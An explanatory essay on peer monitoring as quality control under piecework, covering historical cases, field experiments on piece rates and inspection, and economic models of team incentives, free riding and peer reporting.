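# Peer monitoring as quality control where output quality is hard to observe

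## What is peer monitoring, and why does piecework need it?

In peer monitoring, people check the work of others who do the same kind of job. For example, a weaver might point out a fault on the next loom, or a programmer might read a colleague's code before release. When workers check each other's work, it is also called mutual monitoring.

Peer monitoring matters most under piecework, where a worker earns a fixed sum for each unit produced, however long it takes. The usual alternative is a time rate, where the worker earns a fixed sum per hour or day, however much they produce. Under both systems, economists use the term "principal" for the party who wants the work done well and sets the pay. The principal may be an employer, a client or the operator of an AI system.

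Hugh Raynbird, who wrote an essay on farm labour in 1847, described the pieceworker as someone "whose earnings depend on the quantity of work done". Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi (2017) quote this definition in *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*. They also quote Raynbird's account of how the pieceworker escaped the control a day labourer lived under, "so long as he performs his work to the satisfaction of his master". This condition creates a problem because a master can count sheaves quickly but has to examine the work to know whether he is satisfied with it.

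### Paying for what can be counted

A hypothetical machinist in a glove factory earns 50 pence a pair. If she sews carefully, she finishes ten pairs an hour and earns £5. If she uses longer stitches, which will give way after a month's wear, she finishes twelve and earns £6. If nobody can tell the two kinds of glove apart before they leave the factory, sewing carefully costs her £1 an hour, whereas it would cost her nothing if she were paid a flat £5 an hour.

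Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled this problem in general form. The principal has either several tasks for a worker or one task with several dimensions, such as quantity and quality, and the worker has limited effort to divide among them. When the principal rewards a dimension that is measured, the worker gives up some of that reward with each minute spent on the others, and so shifts effort away from them. Their example was the controversy over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Prendergast (1999) adds the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who will try to hit one even when the state of the game calls for something else.

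One answer is to weaken the incentive. In a talk that MIT Sloan reported, Holmström argued that a fixed salary would lead a teacher to spread effort more evenly between test results and things like creativity. This helps explain why many employers who could easily count output choose not to pay by the piece.

The argument applies only when the two kinds of effort compete and quality is hard to measure. A fitter whose sloppy part jams his own next operation has reason to take care at any piece rate, and a principal who can measure quality cheaply can refuse to pay for bad pieces. The Victorian reformer Edwin Chadwick, whom Alkhatib and colleagues also quote, listed contracts of this second sort, with payment for each hectare "pronounced to be well ploughed" and for each living foal from a mare. Anyone can recognise a living foal, but the employer has to pay someone to judge the ploughing.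 According to Hart (2005), in *Piecework versus Timework in British Wartime Engineering*, piece rates oblige a firm to spend more on inspecting output, while time rates oblige it to spend more on supervising workers who might otherwise slack. Peer monitoring could replace either expense, but under piecework it is mainly the inspection that needs replacing.

### Why quality escapes the principal

Quality is hard to observe when the principal can learn it only at high cost, only after a delay, or not at all. The value of peer monitoring differs across these cases.

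Some quality can be inspected, but only at considerable expense. For example, someone has to redo a long calculation to verify it, or pull at a seam to test it. A principal can limit the cost by using spot checks, in which an expert examines a random sample of the work, and by fining workers caught being careless. A colleague at the next bench may notice the same faults in passing, at almost no cost. Peer monitoring saves money in these cases, but an inspector with a large enough budget could do the same job.

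Some faults show only after the principal has paid. Gloves may split in their second month, and shallow ploughing shows up as a thin crop at harvest, when the weather could also explain it. The principal can postpone payment until the result is known, such as the birth of a foal, but then the worker waits for wages and carries risks that have little to do with care, such as disease in the mare. A colleague working in the next furrow can see how deep the blade goes while there is still time to change it. An inspector who arrives after the field is finished can't learn this, however large the inspection budget.

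The hardest case is work that only another practitioner can judge. An inspector with the piece in hand and unlimited time may still not know whether it is good. In the early twentieth century, the Santa Fe Railway employed "efficiency experts" to set a standard time for each task. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that these experts could gauge how long a known task should take, but that scientific research would have overwhelmed them because it may need any number of attempts before the next step. For such work, the principal depends entirely on peers to judge quality. But a peer report, a statement to the principal about a colleague's work, is itself work whose quality the principal can't easily judge.

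A single job can involve all of these. Reviewing a large computer program takes days, some of its faults appear only after months of use, and a client who doesn't program could not recognise most of them.

### What a check costs the worker who makes it

Monitoring a colleague takes effort at every step. A worker has to observe the work, judge it, and then respond to any fault by correcting it, reporting it to the principal, or sanctioning the colleague responsible.

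Workers on piece rates lose pay when they spend time observing each other. The machinist who sews ten pairs of gloves an hour spends six minutes on each. If she spends six minutes checking her neighbour's seams instead, she gives up 50 pence. On a time rate, she would lose no pay. Piece rates therefore both create a need for peer monitoring and make it more expensive, so a principal may not get it free. Workers must also be able to see one another's work. Nineteenth-century clothing manufacturers delivered fabric to people's homes and collected the finished garments, so a seamstress could not check what others were sewing.

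Judging a piece of work takes skill, attention and some agreement about what counts as good enough. The main advantage of using peers is that they usually have the skill already. They can still misjudge, though, and they needlessly antagonize a coworker if they reject sound work, or may later share the blame if they pass bad work.

Each way of acting has different drawbacks. If the machinist restitches the neighbour's glove, she does unpaid work on a piece that the neighbour will be paid for. Giving advice takes less effort, but it only works if the neighbour follows it. Correction improves the product but doesn't show the principal who needs training or watching. A report does, but it exposes the reporter to resentment and retaliation, and it may lower her own pay if the two workers share a reward. A sanction, such as a sharp remark, a refusal to help or exclusion from the group at lunch,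 keeps the matter among the workers but causes a quarrel with somebody whose help may be useful later.

A worker on an individual piece rate gains little from a neighbour's good stitching. The benefit goes mostly to the principal and the customer, so workers need some other reason to check each other's work, such as shared pay, pride in the trade or dislike of shoddy work.

### Airy's computers

One early piecework system made checking part of production. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the British astronomer George Airy needed tables that would let sailors find their position from the stars. He broke the calculations, which seemed to require trained mathematicians, into simple steps and gave them to "computers", who were teenage boys and young men who knew arithmetic, logarithms and elementary algebra. According to Alkhatib and colleagues, he sent out the tasks by post and paid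 for each completed piece. Two workers did each calculation, and another person compared their answers.

The method replaces a difficult inspection with an easy one. The comparer only has to match two columns of digits, without understanding astronomy or repeating the calculation. Suppose that each of the two computers gets one entry in a hundred wrong, and that their errors are unrelated. Both will then be wrong on about one entry in ten thousand, and the comparer will miss the error only if they wrote the same wrong figure. But Airy had to pay for every result twice, and then pay for the comparison.

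Two features of the work made this possible. First, a calculation has one right answer, so disagreement proves that somebody has made a mistake. Two good essays on the same subject would also differ, but the difference would not indicate a mistake. Second, the computers worked apart. If they had copied from each other or used the same misprinted table of logarithms, they would have made the same errors on the same items. These are called correlated errors, and comparing the results cannot find them. Isolation also helped Airy in a less creditable way. He dismissed his computers at age 23, and Alkhatib and colleagues point out that the computers had so little contact with one another that they had almost no chance to organise against the practice.

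Airy's system is a borderline case of peer monitoring. Neither computer saw the other's work, and the employer appointed the comparer specifically to check it. The clerks and inspectors who policed piecework at the Santa Fe Railway were also appointed checkers. Much peer monitoring is informal. Nobody assigns it or pays for it, and a worker who notices a fault may say nothing without breaking any rule. The principal may never learn that a check took place. An appointed checker is therefore easier to hold to account, while an informal one is cheaper and often better placed to notice faults. Evidence about one kind doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

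### The spread of piecework and the limits of measurement

By the middle of the nineteenth century, employers were using piecework on farms and railways and in textiles and other manufacturing. It suited jobs that were quick to measure, price and evaluate. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who wrote *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), widened the range of such jobs by dividing work into small tasks and timing them. War widened the range further in British sheet metal working, where power presses replaced much skilled handwork around 1940 and semi-skilled workers took over the pressing, drilling and riveting. Hart notes that these narrow, repetitive tasks suited piece rates.

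The figures Alkhatib and colleagues give for the proportion of metal workers on piecework (11% in 1938, 60% in 1942 and 8% by 1961) do not form one series, because they rely on sources for different countries. The 11% and 60% come from Hart and cover only sheet metal working, a section of British engineering in which time rates had been relatively common before the war. For the 8% they cite Carlson (1982), *Time rates tighten their grip on manufacturing industries*, which compares 37 American industries between 1961–68 and 1973–80. British engineering did not see the collapse within twenty years that the combined figures suggest.

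*The Rises and Falls of Piecework-Timework Pay Differentials* (Hart and Roberts, 2025) uses the payroll records of firms in Britain's Engineering Employers' Federation. Pieceworkers made up more than 55% of these firms' adult workforce throughout 1926–1965, and 66% on average. Among skilled engineers, Hart reports that the share rose from 56% in 1931 to a wartime 70% in 1942, then fell to 61% in 1948. The main decline came after 1965. By 2001–2005, only about 1% of British process, plant and machine operatives received any piecework payments, even though that survey category included tips. The American decline was more gradual. *The rise and fall of piecework* (2016), Hart's review for IZA World of Labor, puts the share of manufacturing employees on piecework at 30% in the 1930s, 14% in the 1980s and less than 5% in 2003.

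Alkhatib and colleagues list three possible reasons for the decline of piecework, taken from *The rise and fall of piecework–timework wage differentials* (Hart and Roberts, 2013): better incentive schemes, including rewards for teams; the move of industries such as textiles to other countries; and "multidimensional" work whose quality was too difficult to evaluate. The third is the multitask problem in factory work. According to IZA World of Labor, new technology allowed higher and more exact standards, workers had to meet those standards as well as produce in volume, and a piece rate pushed them towards volume wherever quality was harder to measure.

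Hard-to-observe quality was probably one of several substantial causes of piecework's disappearance. Hart and Roberts (2025) put more emphasis on the expense of setting and renegotiating thousands of piece rates each time a product or a machine changed. Their statistical work explains the pay gap between pieceworkers and timeworkers rather than the disappearance of piecework, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgement.

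Piecework has not vanished. Home-based workers, typically paid by the piece, produce 60% of the women's and children's clothing made in Asia and Latin America, according to IZA World of Labor. Online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork revived payment by the task for labelling data, designing logos and writing software. Their clients face the old difficulty of evaluating the work, and the platforms' reputation scores are notoriously inflated. Alkhatib and colleagues found less written about poor quality among historical pieceworkers than among online ones. One explanation they offer is that a foreman knew the pieceworker and could watch the work directly, whereas an online client sees little more than an account number.

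## What happens to quality when only managers check piecework?

Under piecework, managers usually protect quality by checking some of the pieces and docking the pay of whoever made the bad ones. Peer monitoring is worth having only if it catches faults that managers miss, or catches the same faults for less money. Economists have tested how well managers' checks work on their own in studies of typists, factory hands and farm labourers. The results differ a good deal, and this seems to depend mainly on whether the workers expected to be held responsible for bad pieces.

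### The expected fine

Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, give a simple formula for what a pieceworker stands to lose through careless work. Suppose she makes N pieces a day at a rate of w each, and a fraction E of them are faulty. A manager checks her work with probability m. If he does, he fines her f times the piece rate for each faulty piece. Over many days her pay averages

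w·N·(1 − m·f·E)

From this she subtracts an amount for her effort, which she divides between speed and care, and another for the guilt she feels about bad work, whether or not anyone finds it.

The expected fine is w·N·m·f·E. With a piece rate of 1, an output of 100 pieces a day and a fine of five times the piece rate for each fault found, a worker whose pieces are 10% faulty expects to lose 5 a day if the manager checks one day in ten. Cutting her faults to 2% saves her 4 a day. If the manager checks every other day, the same improvement cuts the expected fine from 25 to 5, saving her 20. If taking care costs her 10 a day in effort and lost output, after allowing for a clearer conscience, she will do it when the manager checks every other day but not when he checks one day in ten. She breaks even when he checks one day in four.

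A manager who wants to check less often could set a higher fine, since m and f enter the formula only as a product. But the fine comes out of the worker's wages, so he can't take more than she earns. At ten times the piece rate, a worker with ten faulty pieces in a hundred loses the whole day's pay if the manager catches her. With that fine, if he checks one day in ten, care saves her only 8 a day, which is less than it costs her. He would have to check at least one day in eight.

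Strict checking should also slow her down. When a tenth of her work is faulty, an extra piece earns her 0.95 on average under the lenient manager but only 0.75 under the strict one, so she has less reason to hurry. Heywood and colleagues quote the economist Edward Lazear, who warned in 1995 that a typist who loses a lot of money for each error may type too slowly.

On a time rate, the worker in this model faces no fine. She avoids faults out of guilt and because she might eventually lose her job after repeated reprimands. Moving her to a piece rate doesn't have to lower quality, because she should take more care than she did on the time rate if the expected fine is large enough.

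### Typists under light and heavy inspection

To test this, Heywood and colleagues paid an IT company in Shenzhen, China, to run a data-entry job as a four-week internship for university students. More than 200 applied, of whom 60 were chosen at random and then randomly assigned to a morning or an afternoon shift. One student dropped out early. The students typed in questionnaires that another firm had already entered and checked, so a computer could count every mistake, including those in work no manager had looked at.

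Each day the managers checked half of the morning shift and a tenth of the afternoon shift, chosen at random. The students didn't know that the shifts were checked at different rates. After three days of training, they worked for seven days at a time rate of 50 yuan a day, and could be reprimanded for mistakes but not lose pay. For the last ten days they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for any mistakes the managers found.

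| Shift | Errors, time rate | Errors, piece rate | Words a day, time rate | Words a day, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% checked daily | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% checked daily | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

On the time rate, both shifts had the same error rate, but the closely checked students typed a fifth less than the lightly checked ones. Heywood and colleagues suggest that close supervision without a financial incentive discouraged them. Under the piece rate, the lightly checked students typed 12% more than before and their error rate rose slightly, while the closely checked students typed 8% more and their error rate fell slightly. The resulting gap of 0.32 percentage points between the shifts is statistically significant, although the closely checked students' own improvement is not in this simple comparison of averages.

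These changes are in the direction the model predicts, but they are small. The gap is about three mistakes in every thousand words. One likely reason is that the fine was also small, with a multiple f of 1.5 compared with 5 in the example above. A student who finished 50 questionnaires with 4% errors earned 60 yuan if nobody checked her and 56.40 if somebody did. Her expected loss was 0.36 yuan a day in the afternoon shift and 1.80 in the morning shift. A heavier fine might have improved accuracy much more, or cut output further, but the experiment didn't test one.

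All the closely checked students worked in the morning and all the lightly checked ones in the afternoon, so the time of day might explain part of the difference in output. Comparing each shift before and after the change in pay removes any constant difference between the shifts, and the result for errors remains. But every student moved to the piece rate at the same time, so some of the rise in output could be due to practice.

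The students' attitudes mattered about as much as the checking did. Heywood and colleagues asked them to rate how meaningful they found the job, from 0 to 4. Each extra point was associated with an error rate 0.18 percentage points lower and almost 700 more words a day. This is a correlation, since attitudes can't be randomly assigned, but it suggests that the guilt term in the model matters. They project that committed students on a time rate with few checks would do about as well, in both quantity and accuracy, as uncommitted students on a piece rate with many checks. An employer could therefore spend money on choosing staff carefully instead of on inspecting their work.

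### Secret inspection in Chinese factories

The students knew that a manager might count their mistakes, but the workers studied in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) had good reason to think that nobody would. They worked in five factories in Fujian province that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. They did simple jobs, such as packing finished goods or wedging parts into clock modules. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the output and didn't record who had made the inspected pieces. The expected fine in the formula was therefore practically zero for an individual worker.

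The researchers then hired inspectors to examine every unit in secret, in a separate room or after the workers had gone home. Over nine sessions between 2009 and 2012, they collected 2,272 hourly observations on 126 workers. Each session began with a normal period. Then half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups later swapped. In one session with reported figures, the bonus averaged about 40% of base pay.

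The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the encouraging letter alone, but it also raised the defect rate, by 72.4% on the preferred estimate. A quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to each record before taking logarithms, and percentage changes from a base near zero can look dramatic. The plain averages are easier to interpret. In the normal period 0.9% of possible defects occurred, compared with 1.2% with the encouraging letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The number of sound units still went up. Whether the bonus was worthwhile would depend on the cost of a defect, so it would have suited a factory that could discard a bad clock at little cost but might not have suited a maker of burglar alarms.

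Nearly all of the bonus's effect came from workers whose base pay was an hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers already on piece rates, the bonus raised output by only 3.7%, and the researchers found no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues tentatively suggest that these workers were already working nearly as fast as they could, so the bonus changed little.

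Piece rates may still harm quality. In the paper's model, a worker on a piece rate has already shifted effort from quality to quantity before any bonus is introduced, so the damage may have been done before the secret inspectors arrived. Also, each factory, not the researchers, had chosen the kind of base pay according to its main product, so the two groups could differ in other ways, though the managers thought they did not.

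### Why some studies find a loss of quality and others none

Several earlier experiments with piece rates and bonuses had found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues argue that in most of them, workers knew someone could see the quality of their work and expected to stay with the same employer, so they had a reputation to protect even when their pay did not depend on quality. The most informative comparison is an earlier experiment by two of the team, Hossain and List, in one of the same Fujian factories. They offered a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that workers let quality slip.

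Sometimes the penalty for bad work isn't called a fine. In Lazear's study of a company that fitted car windshields, workers on a piece rate had to replace any badly fitted glass at their own expense. Heywood and colleagues describe an experiment by Lan Shi (2010) in which tree thinners on a piece rate had to redo any sampled trees that fell below the standard. They thinned more trees than workers on an hourly wage, with no loss of quality. Redoing a piece takes time that a pieceworker could have spent making another one. In both cases the expected penalty was probably high enough to make care worthwhile.

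Academic referees can behave differently on two parts of the same job. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees for submitting their reports on time. The reports came faster, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' names, were no worse. However, the referees wrote slightly shorter reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names.

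Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in piece-rate labor markets*, hired casual day labourers in rural Malawi to sort beans by type and quality, and varied how strictly their work was inspected. Each person first named the lowest piece rate they would accept. The researchers then drew a rate at random and hired anyone whose minimum it met. Separately, they randomly chose which workers would face strict quality checks, with lower pay for poor sorting. The researchers could therefore separate two effects of a higher rate that employers usually see together, since it may make people work harder or attract different people. J-PAL's project summary, *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets in Malawi*, gives the sample as 689 people in 12 villages.

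Under strict checks the labourers sorted more accurately but more slowly, as the model predicts. A higher piece rate made people sort more beans, but it didn't attract better sorters. Surprisingly, the labourers did not ask for a higher rate when they knew that someone would check their work, even though the checks made the job harder. Guiteras and Jack calculate that the most profitable contract for the employer combined a low piece rate with strict checks, which they see as a sign that the workers had little bargaining power. The students in Shenzhen did show a dislike of strict checking. At the end of the internship 77% preferred the piece rate to the time rate, but the closely checked students were 13 percentage points less likely to do so than otherwise similar students in the other shift.

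The worker acts on her own estimate of m, and she may have very little to base it on. Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, built a theory on this uncertainty and tested it in the laboratory and in the field. They found that workers on a piece rate could produce both more and better work than workers on a fixed wage. Their explanation is that the worker uses the pay scheme to judge whether her employer can check quality. An employer who couldn't check would be foolish to pay by the piece, so one who does pay that way probably can. In the earlier example, a worker who would otherwise have guessed that m was 0.1 might raise her guess to 0.5 on seeing the contract, and take care for that reason alone.

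This may work best on people who are new to the job. A worker who sends out poor pieces for a month and hears nothing will lower her estimate of the risk, and so will the colleagues she talks to. Heywood and colleagues found that the inspection rate for a student's whole shift explained her errors and output better than the share of days on which managers had checked her personally. They think students may have judged the risk partly from what happened to the people around them. The Fujian workers had been in their factories long enough to know how inspection worked there, and an employer can't mislead such workers about the risk for long.

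These studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Quality fell most where workers were sure that nobody would trace a fault to the person who made it. It held steady or improved where a fault was likely to mean lost money, unpaid time or a damaged reputation for the worker. The size of the effect remains uncertain. The experiments used simple tasks and lasted from one day to four weeks, and the settings differ too much to average the results.

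### A shoe manufacturer that gave up piece rates

Some employers have decided that inspecting piecework isn't worth the trouble. In *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, Freeman and Kleiner (2005) followed a maker of work shoes and boots through its move from piece rates to time rates in the early 1990s. The company, which they call Big Foot, had two unionised plants and was losing business to imports. Its piece rates had drifted out of line over the years, and workers were earning around $20 an hour when similar labour in the area cost closer to $10.

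Productivity was about 6% lower on the time rate, but profits rose. Freeman and Kleiner estimate that in 1996 Big Foot was more than $8.5 million better off than it would have been with its old system, on sales of $135 million. Nearly $6 million of the gain came from lower spending on materials, partly because workers hurried less and spoiled less leather. The company also cut six inspectors' jobs in each plant, saving $538,000 a year.

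That last figure, the cost of managers' checking, comes to roughly $45,000 per inspector and 0.4% of sales. Even if Big Foot had kept its piece rates and persuaded the workers to do all the inspecting for free, it would have directly saved only a small part of what it gained by changing the whole system. Saving inspectors' wages is therefore a rather weak argument for peer monitoring, at least in a business like this one. A stronger argument would be that colleagues prevent losses that inspectors don't.

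The case provides less evidence about quality. Freeman and Kleiner report more errors after Big Foot abandoned piece rates, and more shoes that it had to sell cheaply as factory seconds, although Heywood and colleagues cite the firm as one that improved quality by making the change. Freeman and Kleiner blame the new product lines, which workers had to learn to make. The number of styles rose from 106 in 1985 to 187 in 1996. Big Foot also reorganised production, replaced managers and lowered wages for new staff in the same years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the pay system. *The Decline of 'Piece Rate' Compensation in Manufacturing*, a digest from the NBER, the American economic research bureau, describes a study of an auto parts company and a shoe manufacturer that had both dropped piece rates, and also concludes that the move may have helped profits.

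### What inspection costs and what it misses

Close checking can cost an employer more in lost output than in inspectors' salaries. In Shenzhen, closely checked students on the piece rate typed 3,700 fewer words a day than lightly checked ones and made about 176 fewer mistakes. If the checking caused the whole difference, the employer lost some 20 correct words for each mistake avoided. That trade is worthwhile for drug dosages but not for a marketing survey. Part of the gap existed before the piece rate began and may reflect the time of day, so the true loss per mistake avoided could be smaller.

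The Shenzhen managers also had a set of correct answers to check against. Few employers have one, because an employer who already had the correct answers would have no reason to pay anyone to type them in again. Ordinary inspectors overlook some faults, which weakens the incentive to take care in the same way as checking less often. Suppose the manager in the earlier example checks every other day but notices only 40% of the faults. Taking care then saves the worker 8 a day instead of 20, so she stops doing it. If he notices fewer than a quarter of the faults, he can't make care worth her while at that fine, even by checking every piece she makes.

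Partial inspection can also lower the quality of whatever the inspector can't check, because of the multitask problem. Suppose a glove inspector can see a crooked seam but not a weak thread. Fining the machinist for crooked seams gives her a reason to sew straighter, but she may find the time by taking less care over the thread. If she does, her gloves will look better at inspection but hold up less well for customers.

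When a product is made in several steps, later work can hide earlier faults. At the Fujian alarm factory, each worker plugged a circuit into a plastic shell, stuck on a label, folded the instructions and packed everything into a box. An inspector has to open the box to find a badly seated circuit, while a worker at the next table could have seen the mistake being made. If the factory keeps no record of who packed the box, the inspector also won't know whom to fine.

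Other losses don't show in the product. Freeman and Kleiner point out that pieceworkers may waste material, risk injury to save a few seconds, or keep a faster method to themselves for fear the company will cut the rate. One manager at Big Foot told them it was not unusual for workers to disable their machines before going home so that nobody else could use them. Inspecting the finished boots would not reveal this, but workers on the next shift would find out when they tried to use the machines.

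## Why would one worker check another's work?

A glove machinist paid 50 pence for every six minutes of sewing loses pay whenever she stops to check her neighbour's seams. She may even be better off if her neighbour works badly. Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010) point out in *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* that some firms cut the piece rate when workers produce more than expected, so their workers will welcome a colleague who slacks. Anyone competing with that colleague for promotion will also welcome the slacking.

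An employer who wants peer monitoring has to change who loses money when a bad piece gets through, or rely on motives other than money.

### Giving the checker a stake

Under a group piece rate, the employer pays a team for each unit and the members divide the money. Petersen (1994), in *Individual, Collective, and Systems Rationality in Work Groups*, describes it as a common remedy where the employer can measure only the team's output, or where one worker's output depends on how hard the others work. In the American surveys he used, 96–100% of incentive-paid workers in cotton, footwear and clothing were on individual schemes, while 60–70% of those in meatpacking, box-making and wooden furniture were on group schemes. This suggests that employers chose group pay because they could not measure each worker's output, rather than because they wanted workers to check each other.

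A group piece rate doesn't automatically reward quality. A team paid for every glove, good or bad, loses nothing when one splits a month later. Its members have a reason to look for faults only if the employer refuses to pay for faulty gloves, and the employer can do that only if somebody finds them.

Profit sharing gives workers a fraction of the surplus the whole group produces. Faults that appear late still reduce the workers' shares, since returned gloves and lost customers lower profits. However, the money arrives months later, and workers can rarely connect it with a particular seam.

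With joint liability, the employer fines the whole team for a defect, whoever caused it. This can give each member a large stake in the others' work, but the law or a labour agreement may forbid it. *Individual accountability in teams* (Marx and Squintani, 2009) cites Italian labour law, which requires an employer to show that the particular employee failed in a duty, and a 1999 agreement that barred Ford from punishing a member of the United Auto Workers without establishing individual guilt.

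Sometimes a worker checks another's work because its faults slow her own. If a badly cut panel takes a machinist three extra minutes to sew, and she loses 25 pence as a result, she will glance at each panel and send the bad ones back to the cutter. She will do this even if they don't share pay. But she will look only for faults that slow her down, so she won't check for a weak thread that would break in the customer's hands.

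A threat to everyone's jobs works differently because each worker could lose her whole job rather than a share of one. Suppose losing it would cost her £10,000, and one faulty pair of gloves raises the chance of the factory closing by one in a million. Catching that pair is then worth a penny to her. The threat could lead her to check a product whose failure might ruin the firm, but it gives her almost no reason to check gloves.

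Finally, the employer can pay for inspection directly. A fee for each check covers the lost time, but a worker can collect it without looking carefully. A bounty for each defect found rewards careful looking, but it has to be large when defects are rare. If a check costs £5 of working time and catches half of all defects, and one piece in ten is defective, the bounty must be at least £100. If one piece in a hundred is defective, it must be at least £1,000, which may be more than the defect would have cost.

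### Holmström's result on teams

Group piece rates and profit sharing are shared incentives, rewards that several people gain or lose together. They encourage free riding, which means taking a share of a joint gain while leaving the work of producing it to others.

Suppose a team of three splits its output equally. Each member can take care, which takes effort worth £6 and adds £12 to the team's output. If all three take care, each receives £12, or £6 after subtracting the effort. But a member who slacks while the other two take care receives £8, a third of £24, and spends no effort. Taking care raises a member's own share by only £4 whatever the others do, so each prefers to slack, and they all end up with nothing.

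Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no other way of dividing the output would solve this problem. Suppose one more unit of a member's effort adds x to the team's output and costs her c. The team gains from that effort if x is greater than c. If she receives a fraction s of any extra output, though, she will make the effort only if s·x is greater than c. For her choice to match the team's interest, s must equal 1, and the same holds for every other member. But the fractions of a single sum of money can't add up to more than 1, so they can't all equal 1 in a team of two or more.

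The proof depends on the team dividing exactly what it produces among its members, a condition economists call budget balance. It no longer holds if an outsider can keep the money when the team fails. In the example, an owner could pay each member £12 if total output reaches £36, and nothing otherwise. A member who slacks then saves £6 of effort but loses £12 of pay, so she takes care as long as she expects the others to. Petersen calls this kind of scheme a target rate, and found that about half of American workers on group incentives had one.

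Target rates have two weaknesses. A member who expects a colleague to slack has no reason to take care, since the team will miss the target anyway. The owner also profits when the team misses the target. If one member slacks, the owner keeps £24, so he could secretly pay her £10 to slack and still be £14 ahead, while she would have £10 instead of £6.

A team can penalize low output without paying the penalties to an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low and gives the spared member what the others lose. The contract depends on members disliking risk, so that the likely large loss worries them more than the possible windfall attracts them, and few employers could get staff to accept it.

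None of these contracts uses information about who slacked. Border's (2004) notes on Holmström's proof, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, describe a team whose members see only total output, not each other's effort. Real colleagues often see much more than total output.

### Peer pressure

Kandel and Lazear's *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992) adds the reactions of colleagues to the team problem. In their model, a member who slacks suffers some discomfort, which shrinks as she works harder. She increases her effort until

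(extra team output)/N + (reduction in peer pressure) = (extra cost of effort)

where N is the number of members. In the team of three, taking care earns a member £4 and costs her £6, so she will take care if it also spares her more than £2 worth of discomfort. In a team of 15, her share of the extra £12 is only 80 pence, and it would have to spare her more than £5.20 worth.

Kandel and Lazear distinguish guilt from shame. A worker can feel guilty about a bad seam that nobody else will ever see, but she feels shame only if colleagues can find out who sewed it. Shame, like sanctions, therefore depends on monitoring. Monitoring also figures in their explanation of why partnerships are so common among people in similar occupations, who can judge each other's work. A lawyer, for example, can recognise another lawyer's careless contract.

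In this model, profit sharing gives workers a reason to pressure colleagues who slack, even when it is too weak to make anyone work harder for the money alone. Each worker loses money when a colleague slacks, which wouldn't happen on a fixed wage. But applying pressure is unpleasant, and checking whether a colleague deserves it takes time, so workers can free ride on monitoring just as they can on production.

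### Team size and the cost of looking

Suppose that a defect costs the team £300, which the members share equally. Checking a piece costs the checker £5 in lost time and catches half of the defects, and a defect that she catches costs the team nothing. If the chance of a defect is p and there are N members, a check gains the checker

p × ½ × £300/N = £150p/N

on average. This covers her £5 only if p is at least N/30.

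| Members | Each member's share of a defect | Chance of a defect at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £100 | 10% |
| 6 | £50 | 20% |
| 15 | £20 | 50% |
| 30 | £10 | 100% |
| 60 | £5 | never |

In a team of more than 30, a worker loses money by checking even when every piece is defective. The team as a whole gains from a check whenever the chance of a defect is above 3.3%, because the check then saves more on average than the £5 it costs. In a team of 15 with a defect rate of 10%, each check would save the team an average of £15, but the checker would spend £5 and receive only £1 of the saving.

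Even in a small team, members may wait for each other to check a piece. In a team of three with a 12% defect rate, the first check gains the checker £6 and is worth making. That check removes half of the defects, so a second would gain only £3. Each of the producer's two colleagues would therefore prefer the other to make the first check.

The cost of a check matters as much as the size of the team. In a team of 15, a £5 check pays when 50% of pieces are defective, but if a worker can see a fault in passing, at a cost of 10 pence, looking pays when just 1% are. The £5 check pays at a defect rate of 5% if correcting a fault once stops a colleague from repeating it in the next nine pieces. Freeman and colleagues add that someone who acts against a free rider may gain esteem and influence in the group.

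There is some evidence that size matters in practice. Surveys by Freeman and colleagues found that workers were more likely to act against shirkers in smaller firms, particularly those with some form of shared pay. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) shows in theory that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output, and reports American survey data that fit this result. Neither finding concerns quality checks specifically.

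An employer can avoid dividing the stake among the team by making one person answerable for each piece. If the named checker pays £100 for every defect she misses, a check saves her, on average, £50 multiplied by the chance of a defect. She will therefore check when that chance is at least 10%, whatever the size of the team. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, make the related argument that declaring a single person responsible can solve a free-rider problem. Penalising a named checker works only if the employer eventually discovers the missed defects and the checker earns enough to cover the penalty.

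### When a worker reports a colleague

The checker in the last example acts only to protect her own money. *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* (Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar, 2016) instead assumes that workers are motivated by reciprocity, the wish to treat others as they have treated you. In its model, workers see how much effort each colleague made and can tell a manager about anyone whose effort fell below the group's norm. The manager also has her own imperfect idea of who is slacking, and fines the people she suspects.

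A colleague who falls short of the norm costs every other worker some money. That loss is

s·q·(norm − colleague's effort)

where s is the share of the surplus each worker receives and q is the output from one unit of effort. The worker resents the loss in proportion to λ, her degree of reciprocity. Reporting also has a cost, such as time or awkwardness, which grows faster the more she reports. She keeps reporting until

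marginal cost of reporting = λ·s·q·(norm − colleague's effort)

Suppose four workers each receive 20% of the surplus, and one unit of effort produces £10. If the norm is 8 units and one worker makes only 3, each of the others loses 0.2 × £10 × 5, or £10. If λ is 0.5, the right-hand side is £5. If a worker's first report costs her £2, her second £4 and her third £6, she will make two. If each worker's share falls to 10%, the right-hand side falls to £2.50 and she makes one. At 2%, it is £0.50 and she makes none.

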